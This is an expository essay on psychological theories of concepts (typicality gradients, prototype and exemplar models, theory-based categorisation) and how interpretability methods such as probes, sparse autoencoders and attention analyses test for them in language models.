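Graded typicality ratings don't show that a concept lacks a definition, because people also grade concepts they can define. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others, even though every odd number fully meets the definition. Adults will also say that 400 is a better even number than 798. Rosch herself doubted that people store prototypes.

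Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded in 1997 that typicality and membership come from different psychological processes, because a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, yet both are fully birds. Hampton (2007) replies in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that this doesn't follow. A teacher can use one set of exam marks both to award grades and to decide who passes. Two students who both pass may have very different grades, but that doesn't mean the teacher measured two different abilities.

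In Hampton's threshold model, typicality and membership both depend on an item's similarity to the concept. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. Membership stays near 0 until similarity approaches a threshold, climbs steeply around it, and then levels off near 1. Robins and penguins are both well past the threshold for birds, so both clearly count as birds even though robins are more typical.

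Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, tested the idea on McCloskey and Glucksberg's published data, using 482 items in 17 categories. One group of people had rated typicality and another had judged membership. Hampton fitted this curve:

share of people who say yes = Φ(0.57T − 2.91)

Here T is an item's typicality rating, adjusted for differences between the category lists, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. About 12 per cent of people should say yes to an item with a typicality of 3, and about 48, 86 and 99 per cent to items at 5, 7 and 9. Two extra points of typicality raise the percentage much more in the middle of the scale than at the top.

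The curve fitted well, and even without it the two measures had a correlation of 0.89. Some of that correlation comes from easy items, such as cars, which nobody thinks are animals. But among the 324 items that between 5 and 95 per cent of people had accepted, the predicted and observed shares still correlated at 0.85.

Thirty-six items lay far from the curve, many for understandable reasons. People rated whales, porpoises and seals as more typical of fish than their answers about membership would suggest, and tomatoes and olives as less typical of fruit. They also rated orange juice as more typical of fruit than its membership warranted, presumably because they associate it with fruit. Hampton suggests that people weigh attributes differently in the two tasks, because asking how typical something is presupposes that it belongs. Someone asked how typical Sydney is of American cities will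 probably compare its skyline or traffic with theirs and ignore its location, even though its location rules it out.

Hampton concedes that prototype theory does not cover concepts such as "prime number", so the threshold model does not explain why some odd numbers are rated more typical than others. The model does give a reason not to generalize from odd numbers to concepts such as furniture. Typicality ratings vary for both, but membership varies only for furniture, where it increases with typicality. A definition of furniture gives no reason to expect that pattern.

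### What a probe's score might measure

A linear probe trained on yes/no labels also outputs a number from 0 to 1. This number measures the probe's confidence that the label is "yes", not typicality or degree of membership.

If the training data label every sentence about penguins as being about birds, a good probe should score penguins near 1. That score is right for membership, because penguins are birds, but would be badly wrong as a measure of typicality. If the probe gives 0.5 to the sentence "Robin was late again", it may not distinguish Robin the colleague from a robin, which has nothing to do with how typical robins are or whether they are birds. If the annotator labeled bookends as furniture every time, the probe can learn to classify them confidently even though people disagree about whether they are furniture.

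Extreme scores don't indicate typicality either, since an item can score higher than the average bird just by being further from the non-birds. The score does estimate degree of membership if the training labels record it. For example, if researchers train a probe on the share of people who said each item was a bird, an output of 0.5 means that about half of people would say so.

### A thousand words in more than forty models

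The largest comparison between these classic ratings and language models is *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers digitized Rosch's two sets of ratings and those of McCloskey and Glucksberg, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They examined more than 40 models, most of them decoders such as Llama and Gemma, which predict the next token. The rest included encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once, and the older systems Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector.

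For each word, they took its input embedding (the vector the model assigns to it before any processing) and its activations at every later layer in a sentence of the form "This is a robin". They first tested whether the models group the items as people do. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, assigning each item to the cluster with the nearest average. K-means is the nearest-mean rule without labels, so the test favours categories that are compact around a centre.

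Adjusted mutual information measured how closely the clusters matched the human categories. It is 1 if two groupings of the same items are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance. At each model's best layer, agreement averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Choosing the best layer by its agreement with the human categories inflates all of these figures somewhat.

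The agreement for input embeddings is less clear. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45, but their results for individual models are all below 0.3. Bolik and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight models and got 0.06 to 0.12 for input embeddings and 0.30 to 0.49 at the best layer. So the models seem to group words roughly as people do, but mostly after some processing.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, for example between "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. They computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings, which would be 1 if the model and the people ranked the items in the same order. The table shows selected results, with the three human datasets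 in order.

| Model | Input embeddings | Layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44, 0.35, 0.44 | (has only one layer) |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.13, 0.06, 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.38, 0.28, 0.25 | −0.12, 0.15, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.28, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.11, 0.10 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.15, 0.16, 0.16 | −0.11, 0.02, 0.05 |

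Most correlations across all the models were below 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the rankings. The layers that grouped items best tended to do worse on typicality than the input embeddings. Translating the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian gave similar results. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but largely miss the structure inside them.

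They also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the number of bits needed to say which category an item is in to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. The models' clusters got lower (better) totals than the human categories. This comparison seems unfair because human categories have no coordinates, so their spread has to be measured with the model's vectors, and k-means picks its clusters to keep that spread small. Human categories would probably score worse even if the model's concepts were much like ours.

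### Overlap between sets of latents

Sparse autoencoders might do better, since their latents are supposed to be closer to attributes that people recognize. If "robin" shares more latents with "bird" than "penguin" does, the overlap would resemble Rosch and Mervis's counts of shared attributes.

Bolik and colleagues tested this on the same human ratings. They recorded which latents were active on each word and divided the number active on both words by the number active on either. If "bird" activates 60 latents and "robin" activates 50, with 20 shared, the overlap is 20 out of 90, or 0.22. They ranked the items in each category by their overlap with the category's name and compared this ranking with the human one.

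The correlations varied around zero across categories, in much the same way in Gemma 3 models of different sizes, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. The latents didn't generally improve the grouping of items into categories either. In Llama 3.1, for instance, the best agreement with human categories fell from 0.43 with ordinary activations to 0.30 with sets of latents. A few of the Gemma autoencoders did slightly better than the activations.

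This measure is poorly suited to studying gradation because it treats every latent as on or off. A "bird" latent might be four times as active on "robin" as on "penguin", and both words would count as having it. Using activity levels might help, but probably less than one would hope, because a more specific latent can absorb some of the activity of a general one. The null result is therefore good evidence that typicality doesn't show up in which latents are active, but little evidence of whether it shows up in how active they are.

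### What the similarity measures leave out

Hampton treats typicality as similarity in the attributes that matter to the concept, each with its own weight. Cosine similarity uses every number in the activation, including those that reflect grammar, word frequency or other meanings of the word.

Suppose activations had two numbers, with "bird" at (1, 0), "robin" at (3, 4) and "penguin" at (2, 1). The first number is higher for the robin, which people consider the more typical bird. The second might encode whether a word is also a person's name. The cosine with "bird" is 0.60 for the robin and 0.89 for the penguin, so cosine similarity ranks the penguin as more typical. A probe that used only the first number would rank them correctly. A low correlation between human typicality ratings and cosine similarity therefore shows that typicality doesn't dominate the overall geometry, but the model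 might still represent it in a few directions.

The results could also depend on what items are compared with. Shani and colleagues say they compare items with the category's name, but the captions to their results say the comparison is with the centre of a cluster. A category's name is an ordinary word with its own grammar and associations, and putting it into the test sentence produces oddities such as "This is a furniture". A centre avoids that problem, but an exemplar theorist wouldn't use one, and it depends on which items are on the list. If robins and penguins each appear once, they count equally towards the centre, even though people see or read about robins more often.

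Testing words in isolation is a further limitation. To process "This is a robin", a model does not need to represent how typical a robin is of birds, or even determine whether Robin is a person. People who rate typicality are given the category, but the model may relate robins to birds only when a text requires it.

The models are also fairly small. Shani and colleagues needed access to embeddings, which ruled out closed models, and the largest model they used has 72 billion parameters. Size made little difference to the English results within that range, which is some reason to doubt that scale alone would produce human-like typicality in these measurements. The strongest current models could still give a different result.

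### Graded judgements of what is possible

A method that learns which directions to read has had more success. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent whether an event is probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Their examples are, respectively, chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire and yesterday. Most people would agree that using ice is probable and using yesterday is inconceivable, but people disagree about many events in between.

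Lepori and colleagues started with pairs of sentences that researchers had labelled with these categories. For each pair of neighbouring categories, such as improbable and impossible, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations at the full stop, using the layer that best separated the two categories.

They then measured how far each new sentence lay along each of the three vectors, and used a logistic regression on these three numbers to predict the share of people who would choose each category. They tested the regression by fitting it on all the sentences but one, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for every sentence.

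The table shows six examples from Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. In each, adults judged whether something that "someone is about to" do is possible. The figures are the predicted and observed percentages who said yes. The last column gives, for comparison, the prediction from a regression that used only the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence.

| Event | People | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
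|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| clean a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

On these examples, predictions from the vectors are off by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 37 for predictions from sentence probability. Lepori and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, but across three full sets of human judgements, the vectors also generally did better than sentence probability, random directions and the directions in which activations vary most. They were also better at predicting which events people would disagree about. This matters most for graded membership, because a method could get a good overall correlation just by separating the clear cases.

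The vectors were built from sentences labelled only as probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, without degrees. For the events in the table, the vectors also came from a different set of sentences. The regression was fitted to human percentages, but it used only three numbers per sentence, so most of the information about degree must already have been in the activations. Yes/no labels can evidently produce a direction that also carries information about degree, but researchers can't tell that it does until they compare it with graded judgements.

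These results concern membership rather than typicality. They predict how many people would call an event possible, but don't test whether some clearly possible events are better examples than others. Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. People have stayed awake for more than five days, so those who called staying awake for five days impossible were probably mistaken about human endurance rather than applying a vague concept of possibility. Events may also be an easier case than birds or furniture, because they have a natural order, from unlikely to likely, that a single direction can represent.

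Still, differences in method may explain the contrast with the typicality results. Lepori and colleagues used whole sentences and directions learned for the task, while Shani and colleagues used single words and a general measure of similarity. It would be worth testing the learned directions against Rosch's ratings before concluding that models lack typicality. Model size may also matter, since the directions carried over poorly to new kinds of sentence in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

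### A gap in the model or in the tool

A weak correlation between activations and human ratings has at least two explanations. The model's grading of birds may differ from people's, or it may be similar but the measure fails to detect it. To tell these apart, researchers need the model's own typicality ratings. They could give the model the instructions Rosch gave people, have it rate every item, and compare its ratings with both the human ratings and the activations.

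If the model rated robins as more typical birds than penguins, much as people do, but cosine similarity didn't reflect this, the tool would have missed a gradation that the model can produce. If the model's ratings agreed with the cosine similarities but not with people's ratings, the tool would be working and the model would judge typicality differently from people. Neither Shani and colleagues nor Bolik and colleagues made this comparison. Bolik and colleagues found a match between latents and activations, but both are internal to the model, so the match doesn't show whether they agree with the model's judgements.

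Rosch's typicality ratings have been in print for fifty years, so a model might repeat them from memory. Researchers could avoid this by using new categories and collecting new ratings from people. They should also record activations while the model judges how typical a robin is, because the word on its own may not trigger the relevant computation. If they find a direction that predicts the ratings, they can push the activation along it and see whether the model's rating of a penguin goes up.

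Lepori and colleagues' comparison with sentence probability comes close to part of this control. The probability that a model assigns to a sentence is a crude kind of output, because it also depends on how common the words are and how people usually phrase things. The activations predicted human judgements better than sentence probability did. So poor typicality ratings from a model when asked wouldn't be conclusive either, because its activations might contain a gradation that doesn't appear in its answers.

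## Concepts stored as remembered examples

Exemplar theory holds that a concept is a store of remembered examples. If that is right, tools that look for a concept as a direction in activation space might miss it, because the examples may have no direction in common.

### The context model

*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) turned the idea into a calculation. Its context model assumes that people classify an item using only the stored examples that it calls to mind. The similarity of two items is the product of their scores on each attribute. A match scores 1, and a mismatch scores between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more noticeable differences. The probability of calling an item a bird is its total similarity to the remembered birds, divided by its total similarity to all the remembered examples.

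A shop mannequin shows why the model multiplies the similarities on each attribute instead of adding them. A mannequin matches a person in shape, height and clothing, but nobody takes it for a person. If the similarities were added, these matches could outweigh the fact that the mannequin isn't alive. When they are multiplied, a value close to 0 for "alive" brings the overall similarity close to 0. A single attribute can therefore act much like a necessary condition, although the model contains no definitions.

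Multiplying also gives more weight to a close match with one example than to moderate matches with two. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. An item that differs from one remembered bird in one attribute and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008, or 0.208. An item that differs from each bird in two attributes has a total similarity of 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08. A rule that only counted mismatches would treat the two items alike, because each has four.

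Medin and Schaffer argued that stored examples might explain two earlier findings that seemed to favour prototypes. People who study distorted versions of a pattern can classify the undistorted pattern, which they have never seen, about as well as the versions they studied, and they forget it more slowly. Medin and Schaffer's explanation was that the undistorted pattern resembles many of the studied ones. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, their context model fitted people's choices better than models that add up evidence from separate attributes, which include the simpler prototype models.

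### The generalized context model and exclusive-or

In 1986, Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to attributes that vary continuously, such as size. As Wills explains in *Models of Categorization*, the generalized context model treats items as points in a psychological space, and similarity falls exponentially with distance. The distance between an item i and a stored example j is:

d(i, j) = w₁|i₁ − j₁| + w₂|i₂ − j₂| + …

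Here i₁ and j₁ are the values of the two items on the first attribute, and w₁ is the attention that a person gives to that attribute. This is called city-block distance, because it is like walking along a grid of streets. (For attributes that people struggle to attend to separately, such as hue and saturation, the model uses straight-line distance instead.) The similarity of the two items is:

s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

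The sensitivity, c, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and exp means "e, about 2.718, to the power of". If S_A is the sum of the item's similarities to the stored examples of category A, and S_B is the same sum for category B, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

City-block distance is a sum over attributes, and the exponential turns that sum into a product with one factor per attribute, as in the context model.

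Exclusive-or is a simple case that a model can classify from remembered examples but not from category averages. Category A contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and category B contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both categories average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference-of-means vector is zero. Logistic regression also fails, because a straight line can put at most three of the four items on the correct side. The table shows how the exemplar rule classifies (0, 0) when c is 3 and both attention weights are 1.

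| Stored example | Category | Distance from (0, 0) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | 0.0025 |
| (0, 1) | B | 1 | 0.0498 |
| (1, 0) | B | 1 | 0.0498 |

The similarities add up to 1.0025 for A and 0.0996 for B, so the probability of A is 1.0025 / 1.1021, or about 0.91. By symmetry, the rule is equally accurate on the other three items. This probability depends on the weights as well as the sensitivity. With weights of 0.5 each, the probability would be 0.70.

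Nearly all the evidence that (0, 0) belongs to A comes from its match with its own stored copy. Without that copy in memory, the probability of A would be 0.02, because both examples of B are closer to (0, 0) than (1, 1) is. The exemplar rule stores the four items but not the pattern that defines A, which is that both values are the same. It still generalizes to close neighbours, and gives an item at (0.1, 0.1) a probability of 0.85 of being in A.

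People probably don't rely on stored examples alone. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) discusses experiments on items with six yes/no attributes. One category has the prototype 000000 but includes an exception, 111101, which is much closer to the other category's prototype, 111111. Learners misclassify the exception at first, as a prototype rule would, and get it right later, as an exemplar rule would.

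Wills describes another result that a pure exemplar account has trouble explaining. People learn to sort 32 items into two categories, and then some of the items swap labels. People sometimes assume the items they haven't seen since have swapped too. This suggests they have stored something about the category as a whole, as well as a label for each item.

### Attention as a memory for examples

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, could hold examples in its context (the text it is currently processing) or in the weights it learned during training.

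The context is easier to examine because the calculation that retrieves information from it closely resembles an exemplar model. In an attention head, the current token has a query vector q, and each token it can attend to has a key vector k and a value vector v. The head scores each key's match to the query as exp(q·k / √n), where q and k each have n entries. It then divides each score by the sum of all the scores and uses the results as weights to average the value vectors.

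Suppose a prompt contains labelled examples, and an attention head has the value 1 for each example of A and 0 for each example of B. The head's output is then the query's total similarity to the A examples divided by its total similarity to all the examples, which is the choice rule of the context model. The head measures similarity with a dot product instead of a distance, but if all the keys have the same length, a larger dot product means a smaller distance. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* (2023) draws a similar comparison with MINERVA 2, a model of human memory in which a cue retrieves a blend of all stored traces, weighted by their similarity to the cue.

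Some evidence suggests that trained models use attention in this way. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) studied transformers that predict a number from examples in the context, and found that their attention scores correlated strongly with a standard measure of closeness. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed language models' predictions from the models' attention weights with high accuracy. Their account also explains why a prompt works better when its examples resemble the new case.

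However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that attention compares activations that already include information from earlier text, rather than the examples as they appear in the prompt. One head may retrieve the nearest example, while a head in a later layer matches something more abstract. If earlier layers have already computed whether each example satisfies a rule, a later head can find "similar" examples by comparing those results.

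### Rules in the weights, examples in the context

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, compared how transformers generalize from examples in the prompt and from information learned in training. To illustrate the test, suppose red circles and red squares are called "dax" and blue squares are called "wug". The simplest rule that fits these examples uses only colour, so it makes a blue circle a wug. But a blue circle shares its shape with one dax and its colour with the wug, so someone who compares it with the examples on both attributes could choose either name.

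The first experiments used small transformers trained on artificial items, with lists of numbers in place of colours and shapes. When the labels stayed fixed throughout training, so that a model had to store them in its weights, it followed the rule completely. When the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that the model had to use the examples in its context, it chose the two labels equally often.

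"Exemplar-based" has a loose meaning here. To balance the labels, Chan and colleagues showed the models the equivalent of the blue square twice as often as each of the other items. In the context model, two copies count double, so the models should have answered "wug" about two thirds of the time. The even split shows that the models used both attributes, but not that they added up similarities as Medin and Schaffer proposed.

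Chan and colleagues then tested language models with colour words, shape words and made-up names. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even when all the examples were in its context. Smaller models did so less, and one with a billion parameters behaved much like the small transformers. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn a tendency to follow rules by training on language, which is full of rule-like structure. In support of this, a small transformer also followed the rule in context after training on sequences that required it.

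They didn't test what the language models had learned in their weights, since that would have required controlling the training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) came closer by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts either in its context or through further training. In one test, the facts linked fictional celebrities to descriptions. After training on sentences that began with the name, the model almost never recovered the name from the description, but it was nearly always right when the same sentences were in its context.

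This seems to reverse the earlier pattern, because here the model generalized more flexibly from examples in its context, while what it learned in its weights stayed close to the examples' wording. But recovering a name from a description is a different task from classifying a blue circle, and brief further training may not work like the original training. The advantage of the context also nearly disappeared in the test closest to learning a new concept, where the model was given only the larger category that a made-up category belonged to and had to infer its other properties. So transformers don't always keep examples in the context and abstractions in the weights.

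### Which comes first in training

If a model built its categories from stored examples, one might expect it to learn facts about individual words before regularities about classes of words. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this order in copies of the language model GPT-2 small that other researchers had saved throughout training. They studied classes of verbs, such as those used with recipients ("give" and "sell", as in "gave burritos to the …") and those used with destinations ("go" and "walk").

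For each verb, the researchers averaged the model's next-word predictions over many sentences. They then measured how much these averages differed between verbs of the same class and between verbs of different classes. Predictions for recipient verbs began to differ from those for destination verbs about 50 training steps before predictions within either class began to differ. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time.

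For comparison with GPT-2, Jian and Manning built a simple learner that only counts the words near each verb. In this learner, verbs first diverged individually and later formed classes, the order expected of a learner that starts from examples. They concluded that abstraction drives how GPT-2 learns.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) showed in *Exemplars in Disguise* that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. They simulated learners that start by treating all words as equally likely and estimate each verb's predictions only from that verb's own occurrences. A setting, k, controls how much evidence is needed to move a learner away from this starting point. With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs came first in at least 98 per cent of runs. With k at 1, the classes separated first in 70 per cent of runs and individual differences came first in 17 per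 cent.

Part of the explanation is how the two studies define the start of learning. A learner passes the test for classes if verbs are consistently closer to their own class than to the other, however small the differences are. It passes the test for individual verbs only if the differences reach a fixed size. A learner that changes its predictions slowly can therefore pass the first test while all its differences are still tiny. It can do this without any idea of a class, because "give" and "sell" occur in similar contexts, so separate memories of them will be similar.

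The simulations, which used artificial verbs, show that the order of learning can't determine whether GPT-2 memorizes, but they don't show that it does. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether abstract and item-specific knowledge are separate in such models, since part of what a model learns about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell".

### What a word and its class leave unexplained

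A later study looked inside the models instead of at their predictions. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged each word's activations separately for its uses in each class, and split each average into four parts:

M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

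Here μ is the overall average, α is what the word adds in either class, and β is what the class adds to any word. The remainder, γ, is the interaction specific to that word in that class. Suppose each activation were a single number, and "walk" averaged 2 as a noun and 10 as a verb, while "talk" averaged 2 as a noun and 6 as a verb. The overall average is 5, "walk" adds 1, and being a verb adds 3, so without an interaction "walk" as a verb would average 9. It actually averages 10, so the interaction is 1.

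They applied this to six small language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For each part, the table gives its share of the differences between these averages, as a range across the six models.

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

The interaction was almost absent before the first layer, grew with depth, and contained information about the class. Houghton and colleagues removed from the activations the direction that verbs share, then trained a separate linear probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, these probes were right 90 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For subjects and objects, the figures were 80 and 84 per cent.

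A difference-of-means vector for "verb", averaged over many words, would therefore capture what being a verb adds to every word but not how it changes "walk" in particular. Like the steering results, this is evidence against treating a concept as the same displacement everywhere.

The interaction is weaker evidence for stored examples. Each average covers at least ten uses of a word, so the interaction reflects "walk" as a verb in general, not any remembered occasion. It may also arise because "walk" means something slightly different as a noun. When Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language with no interactions, many non-linear ones still produced a small interaction, so some of the effect may come from how networks compute rather than from anything they have memorized.

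### Two rules for the same activations

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, applied a prototype rule and an exemplar rule to the same activations from Llama-3-70B. They gave the model descriptions of everyday objects and recorded its activation just before it named each one. They then used these activations to sort 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food.

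The prototype rule chose the category with the nearest average, leaving out the object being classified. The exemplar rule compared the object x with every other object e, and chose the category K with the most support:

support for K = average over e in K of exp(−β × d(x, e))

This is close to the generalized context model, with β in place of c. It differs mainly in averaging the similarities instead of adding them, so large categories have no advantage. The exemplar rule was right 87.5 per cent of the time, and the prototype rule 90.9 per cent. With an earlier version of the categories, the figures were 88.6 and 92.4 per cent.

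Both rules work well, but the small advantage of prototypes doesn't show that the model uses them, because each rule describes how a researcher can sort the activations, and the model never had to sort objects into these categories. The researchers picked the value of β that gave the best result, 100, which makes the exemplar rule depend almost entirely on the nearest objects. An object 0.05 further away than another gets about 1/150 of the weight.

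Each of their "exemplars" is an activation for a kind of object, such as dogs, rather than a memory of an individual thing, so it may already summarize many dogs. The exemplar rule could therefore succeed here even if the model stored only a prototype for each kind. A more informative comparison would fit both rules to a model's own choices, including its mistakes. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) does this for people and for models that learn artificial categories.

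### What the standard tools would report

Suppose a model classified items by comparing them with stored examples, and its activations for four kinds of item had the exclusive-or arrangement. A difference-of-means probe would find nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the model lacked the concept. But in a later layer, the model might add up the similarities and record the total as a single number. A linear probe could then find a direction for the concept, but not the stored examples used to compute it.

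Steering would also fail where the examples are compared. Adding (0, −1) to (0, 1) gives (0, 0), which is a member of A. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is also a member of A. Each change works for its own item, but the steering vector is the average of the two changes, which is zero.

A sparse autoencoder might have a separate latent for each example. The researcher would then see several narrow concepts, or perhaps one concept split across latents, because nothing in the dictionary shows that the model treats the examples as one category. Two latents could instead identify A together. If one were active whenever x − y was below 0.5 and the other whenever y − x was below 0.5, only the items in A would activate both. But each latent would be active on three of the four items, so a researcher who named them one at a time would miss the category.

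### Probes that keep their examples

One remedy is a probe that stores examples. A nearest-neighbour probe gives a new activation the label of the closest stored activation, or the majority label among the closest few. A kernel probe uses all the stored examples but gives more weight to closer ones, as in the rule Xu and colleagues used. Either can learn exclusive-or if it has several examples near each corner.

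Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed a related method, concept activation regions, in 2022. A researcher uses activations from examples with and without the concept to train a classifier with a curved boundary, and treats everything on one side as the concept's region. The region can have several separate parts, so the examples don't have to lie in one direction. The classifier keeps only the examples that determine the boundary, and gives each its own weight.

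These probes let a researcher look up which examples produced a classification. A kernel probe's total similarity also shows when an activation resembles none of the stored examples. The choice probability can't show this. In the exclusive-or case, an item at (−5, −5) is far from every example but still gets a probability of 0.91 for A.

But the researcher supplies the stored examples, and the model may never have encountered them. If a model used a strict definition of "bird", activations for birds might still lie near one another, and a nearest-neighbour probe would do well even though the model never compared neighbours. The probe's success shows only that neighbours tend to share a label. The result also depends on how the researcher measures distance. Houghton and colleagues rescaled every number in their activations because a few very large ones would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

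Flexible probes also need strict tests. If a test item is among the stored examples, it matches itself perfectly, so a nearest-neighbour probe would appear to work even with random labels. Researchers should therefore leave the item out of the store, as Xu and colleagues did, and preferably also leave out near-copies, such as reworded versions of the same sentence.

### Tracing an answer to its examples

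Training-data attribution aims to identify the training examples that influenced a model's output. It estimates how the output would change if a particular example had been missing. Retraining a large model without each example would take far too much computation, so most methods approximate the effect, often based on how each example would change the weights.

If a model stores examples, this method should show that each answer depends on a few similar ones. In the exclusive-or case, removing (0, 0) from memory lowers the probability that (0, 0) belongs to A from 0.91 to 0.02, while removing (1, 1) hardly changes it. In a prototype model that averages a hundred birds, removing any one bird moves the average only slightly, and by the same amount whichever creature the model classifies next.

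To support exemplar theory, researchers would have to show that the influence of individual training examples predicts the model's errors on new items better than a prototype or a rule does. Showing that training examples influence the model isn't enough, because a prototype or a learned definition also comes from training examples. Influence concentrated on similar examples is also ambiguous, because similar texts tend to change a network's weights in similar ways.

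Research on how training data shape categories is at an early stage. *LECAT* (2026) tests whether language models have memorized the attributes of categories, can extend them to new cases, and apply them only where they fit the context. It also sorts statements about categories into five types, which researchers can use to analyze or create training data.

Researchers can test this theory more directly in the context than in the weights, because the examples in a prompt are visible and easy to remove. They could delete one labelled example, or stop the language model from attending to it, and measure how the answer changes. The generalized context model predicts the size of the change from the example's similarity to the new item. If the language model instead follows a rule, deleting an example should make little difference as long as the remaining examples still imply that rule.

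## Concepts that depend on causal and explanatory knowledge

In prototype and exemplar theories, people classify things by similarity, either to an average or to remembered examples. In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity can't explain what holds a concept together, because any two things are alike in countless ways. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, can be dropped and can't hear. Something must first determine which attributes count, and Murphy and Medin thought that people's beliefs about causes and explanations do.

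A standard measure of similarity, from Amos Tversky, has the gap they were pointing to. As Laurence and Margolis explain it, the measure compares the attributes of an item with those of a concept:

similarity = shared attributes − attributes only the concept has − attributes only the item has

Each term in the formula is a sum of attribute weights. Suppose "bird" has six attributes, each with a weight of 1. A canary with four of them and no others scores 4 for those it has minus 2 for those it lacks, or 2. A chicken with only one scores 1 − 5 = −4. If that one attribute is laying eggs and we raise its weight to 10, the chicken scores 10 − 5 = 5. The formula works with any weights, so it can't explain why people use the ones they do.

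Murphy and Medin's best-known example is a man at a party who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. People conclude that he is drunk, although few would list "jumps into pools fully clothed" among the attributes of drunk people. They classify him as drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did. If a child had been drowning in the pool, people would explain the jump differently and wouldn't think he was drunk.

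### What a thing resembles and what it is

If explanations matter in this way, people should sometimes put a thing in one category while agreeing that it looks more like another. Lance Rips tested this with his story about the sorp, the birdlike creature that came to look like an insect after an environmental accident. In another version, the creature changed because it grew up, as a caterpillar does. People then judged that the young form looked more like a bird but was more likely to be an insect, so the cause of the change affected how they classified it.

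Frank Keil ran similar experiments with children. In one story, doctors altered a raccoon until it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children mostly said it was now a skunk, but most nine- and ten-year-olds said it was still a raccoon. In another story, someone made a coffee pot into a bird feeder, and children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder. The older children seemed to believe that what an animal is depends on something inside it, while what an artefact is depends more on its form and use.

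Rips also asked people to imagine a round object midway in size between the largest American quarter they had seen and the smallest pizza. They judged it about equally similar to both but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because quarters come in one size. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, notes that others have had trouble replicating this result and doubts that it depends on causal beliefs, since anyone who has seen a few pizzas and quarters knows that pizzas vary more. In an experiment by Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak, people learned to recognize the work of two abstract painters, one with a more varied style. They tended to attribute a picture equally distant from both styles to the more varied painter, though they had no theory of why the styles differed.

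The sorp results are also less secure than they look. Rips had asked the same people about similarity, typicality and membership on one page, which may have suggested that the answers should differ. Zachary Estes and Hampton gave the typicality and membership questions to separate groups, and the difference disappeared. Most people put the creature in whichever category it resembled, even when its offspring were birdlike. When the same people answered both questions, the difference came back, but their answers about membership were around 50 per cent, as if they were unsure or divided.

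It would be hard to explain every case this way, though. Laurence and Margolis point out that everyone accepts that a plucked bird is still a bird and that a convincing toy tiger isn't a tiger. Smallpox is a clearer case, because its fever and rash are effects of the disease, and someone could have either the symptoms or the disease without the other. A defender of similarity can reply that people compare hidden attributes as well as visible ones. On that view, biologists moved whales from the fish to the mammals because whales resemble mammals more once we consider how they breathe and feed their young. The reply may be right, but somebody still had to decide that breathing matters more than having fins.

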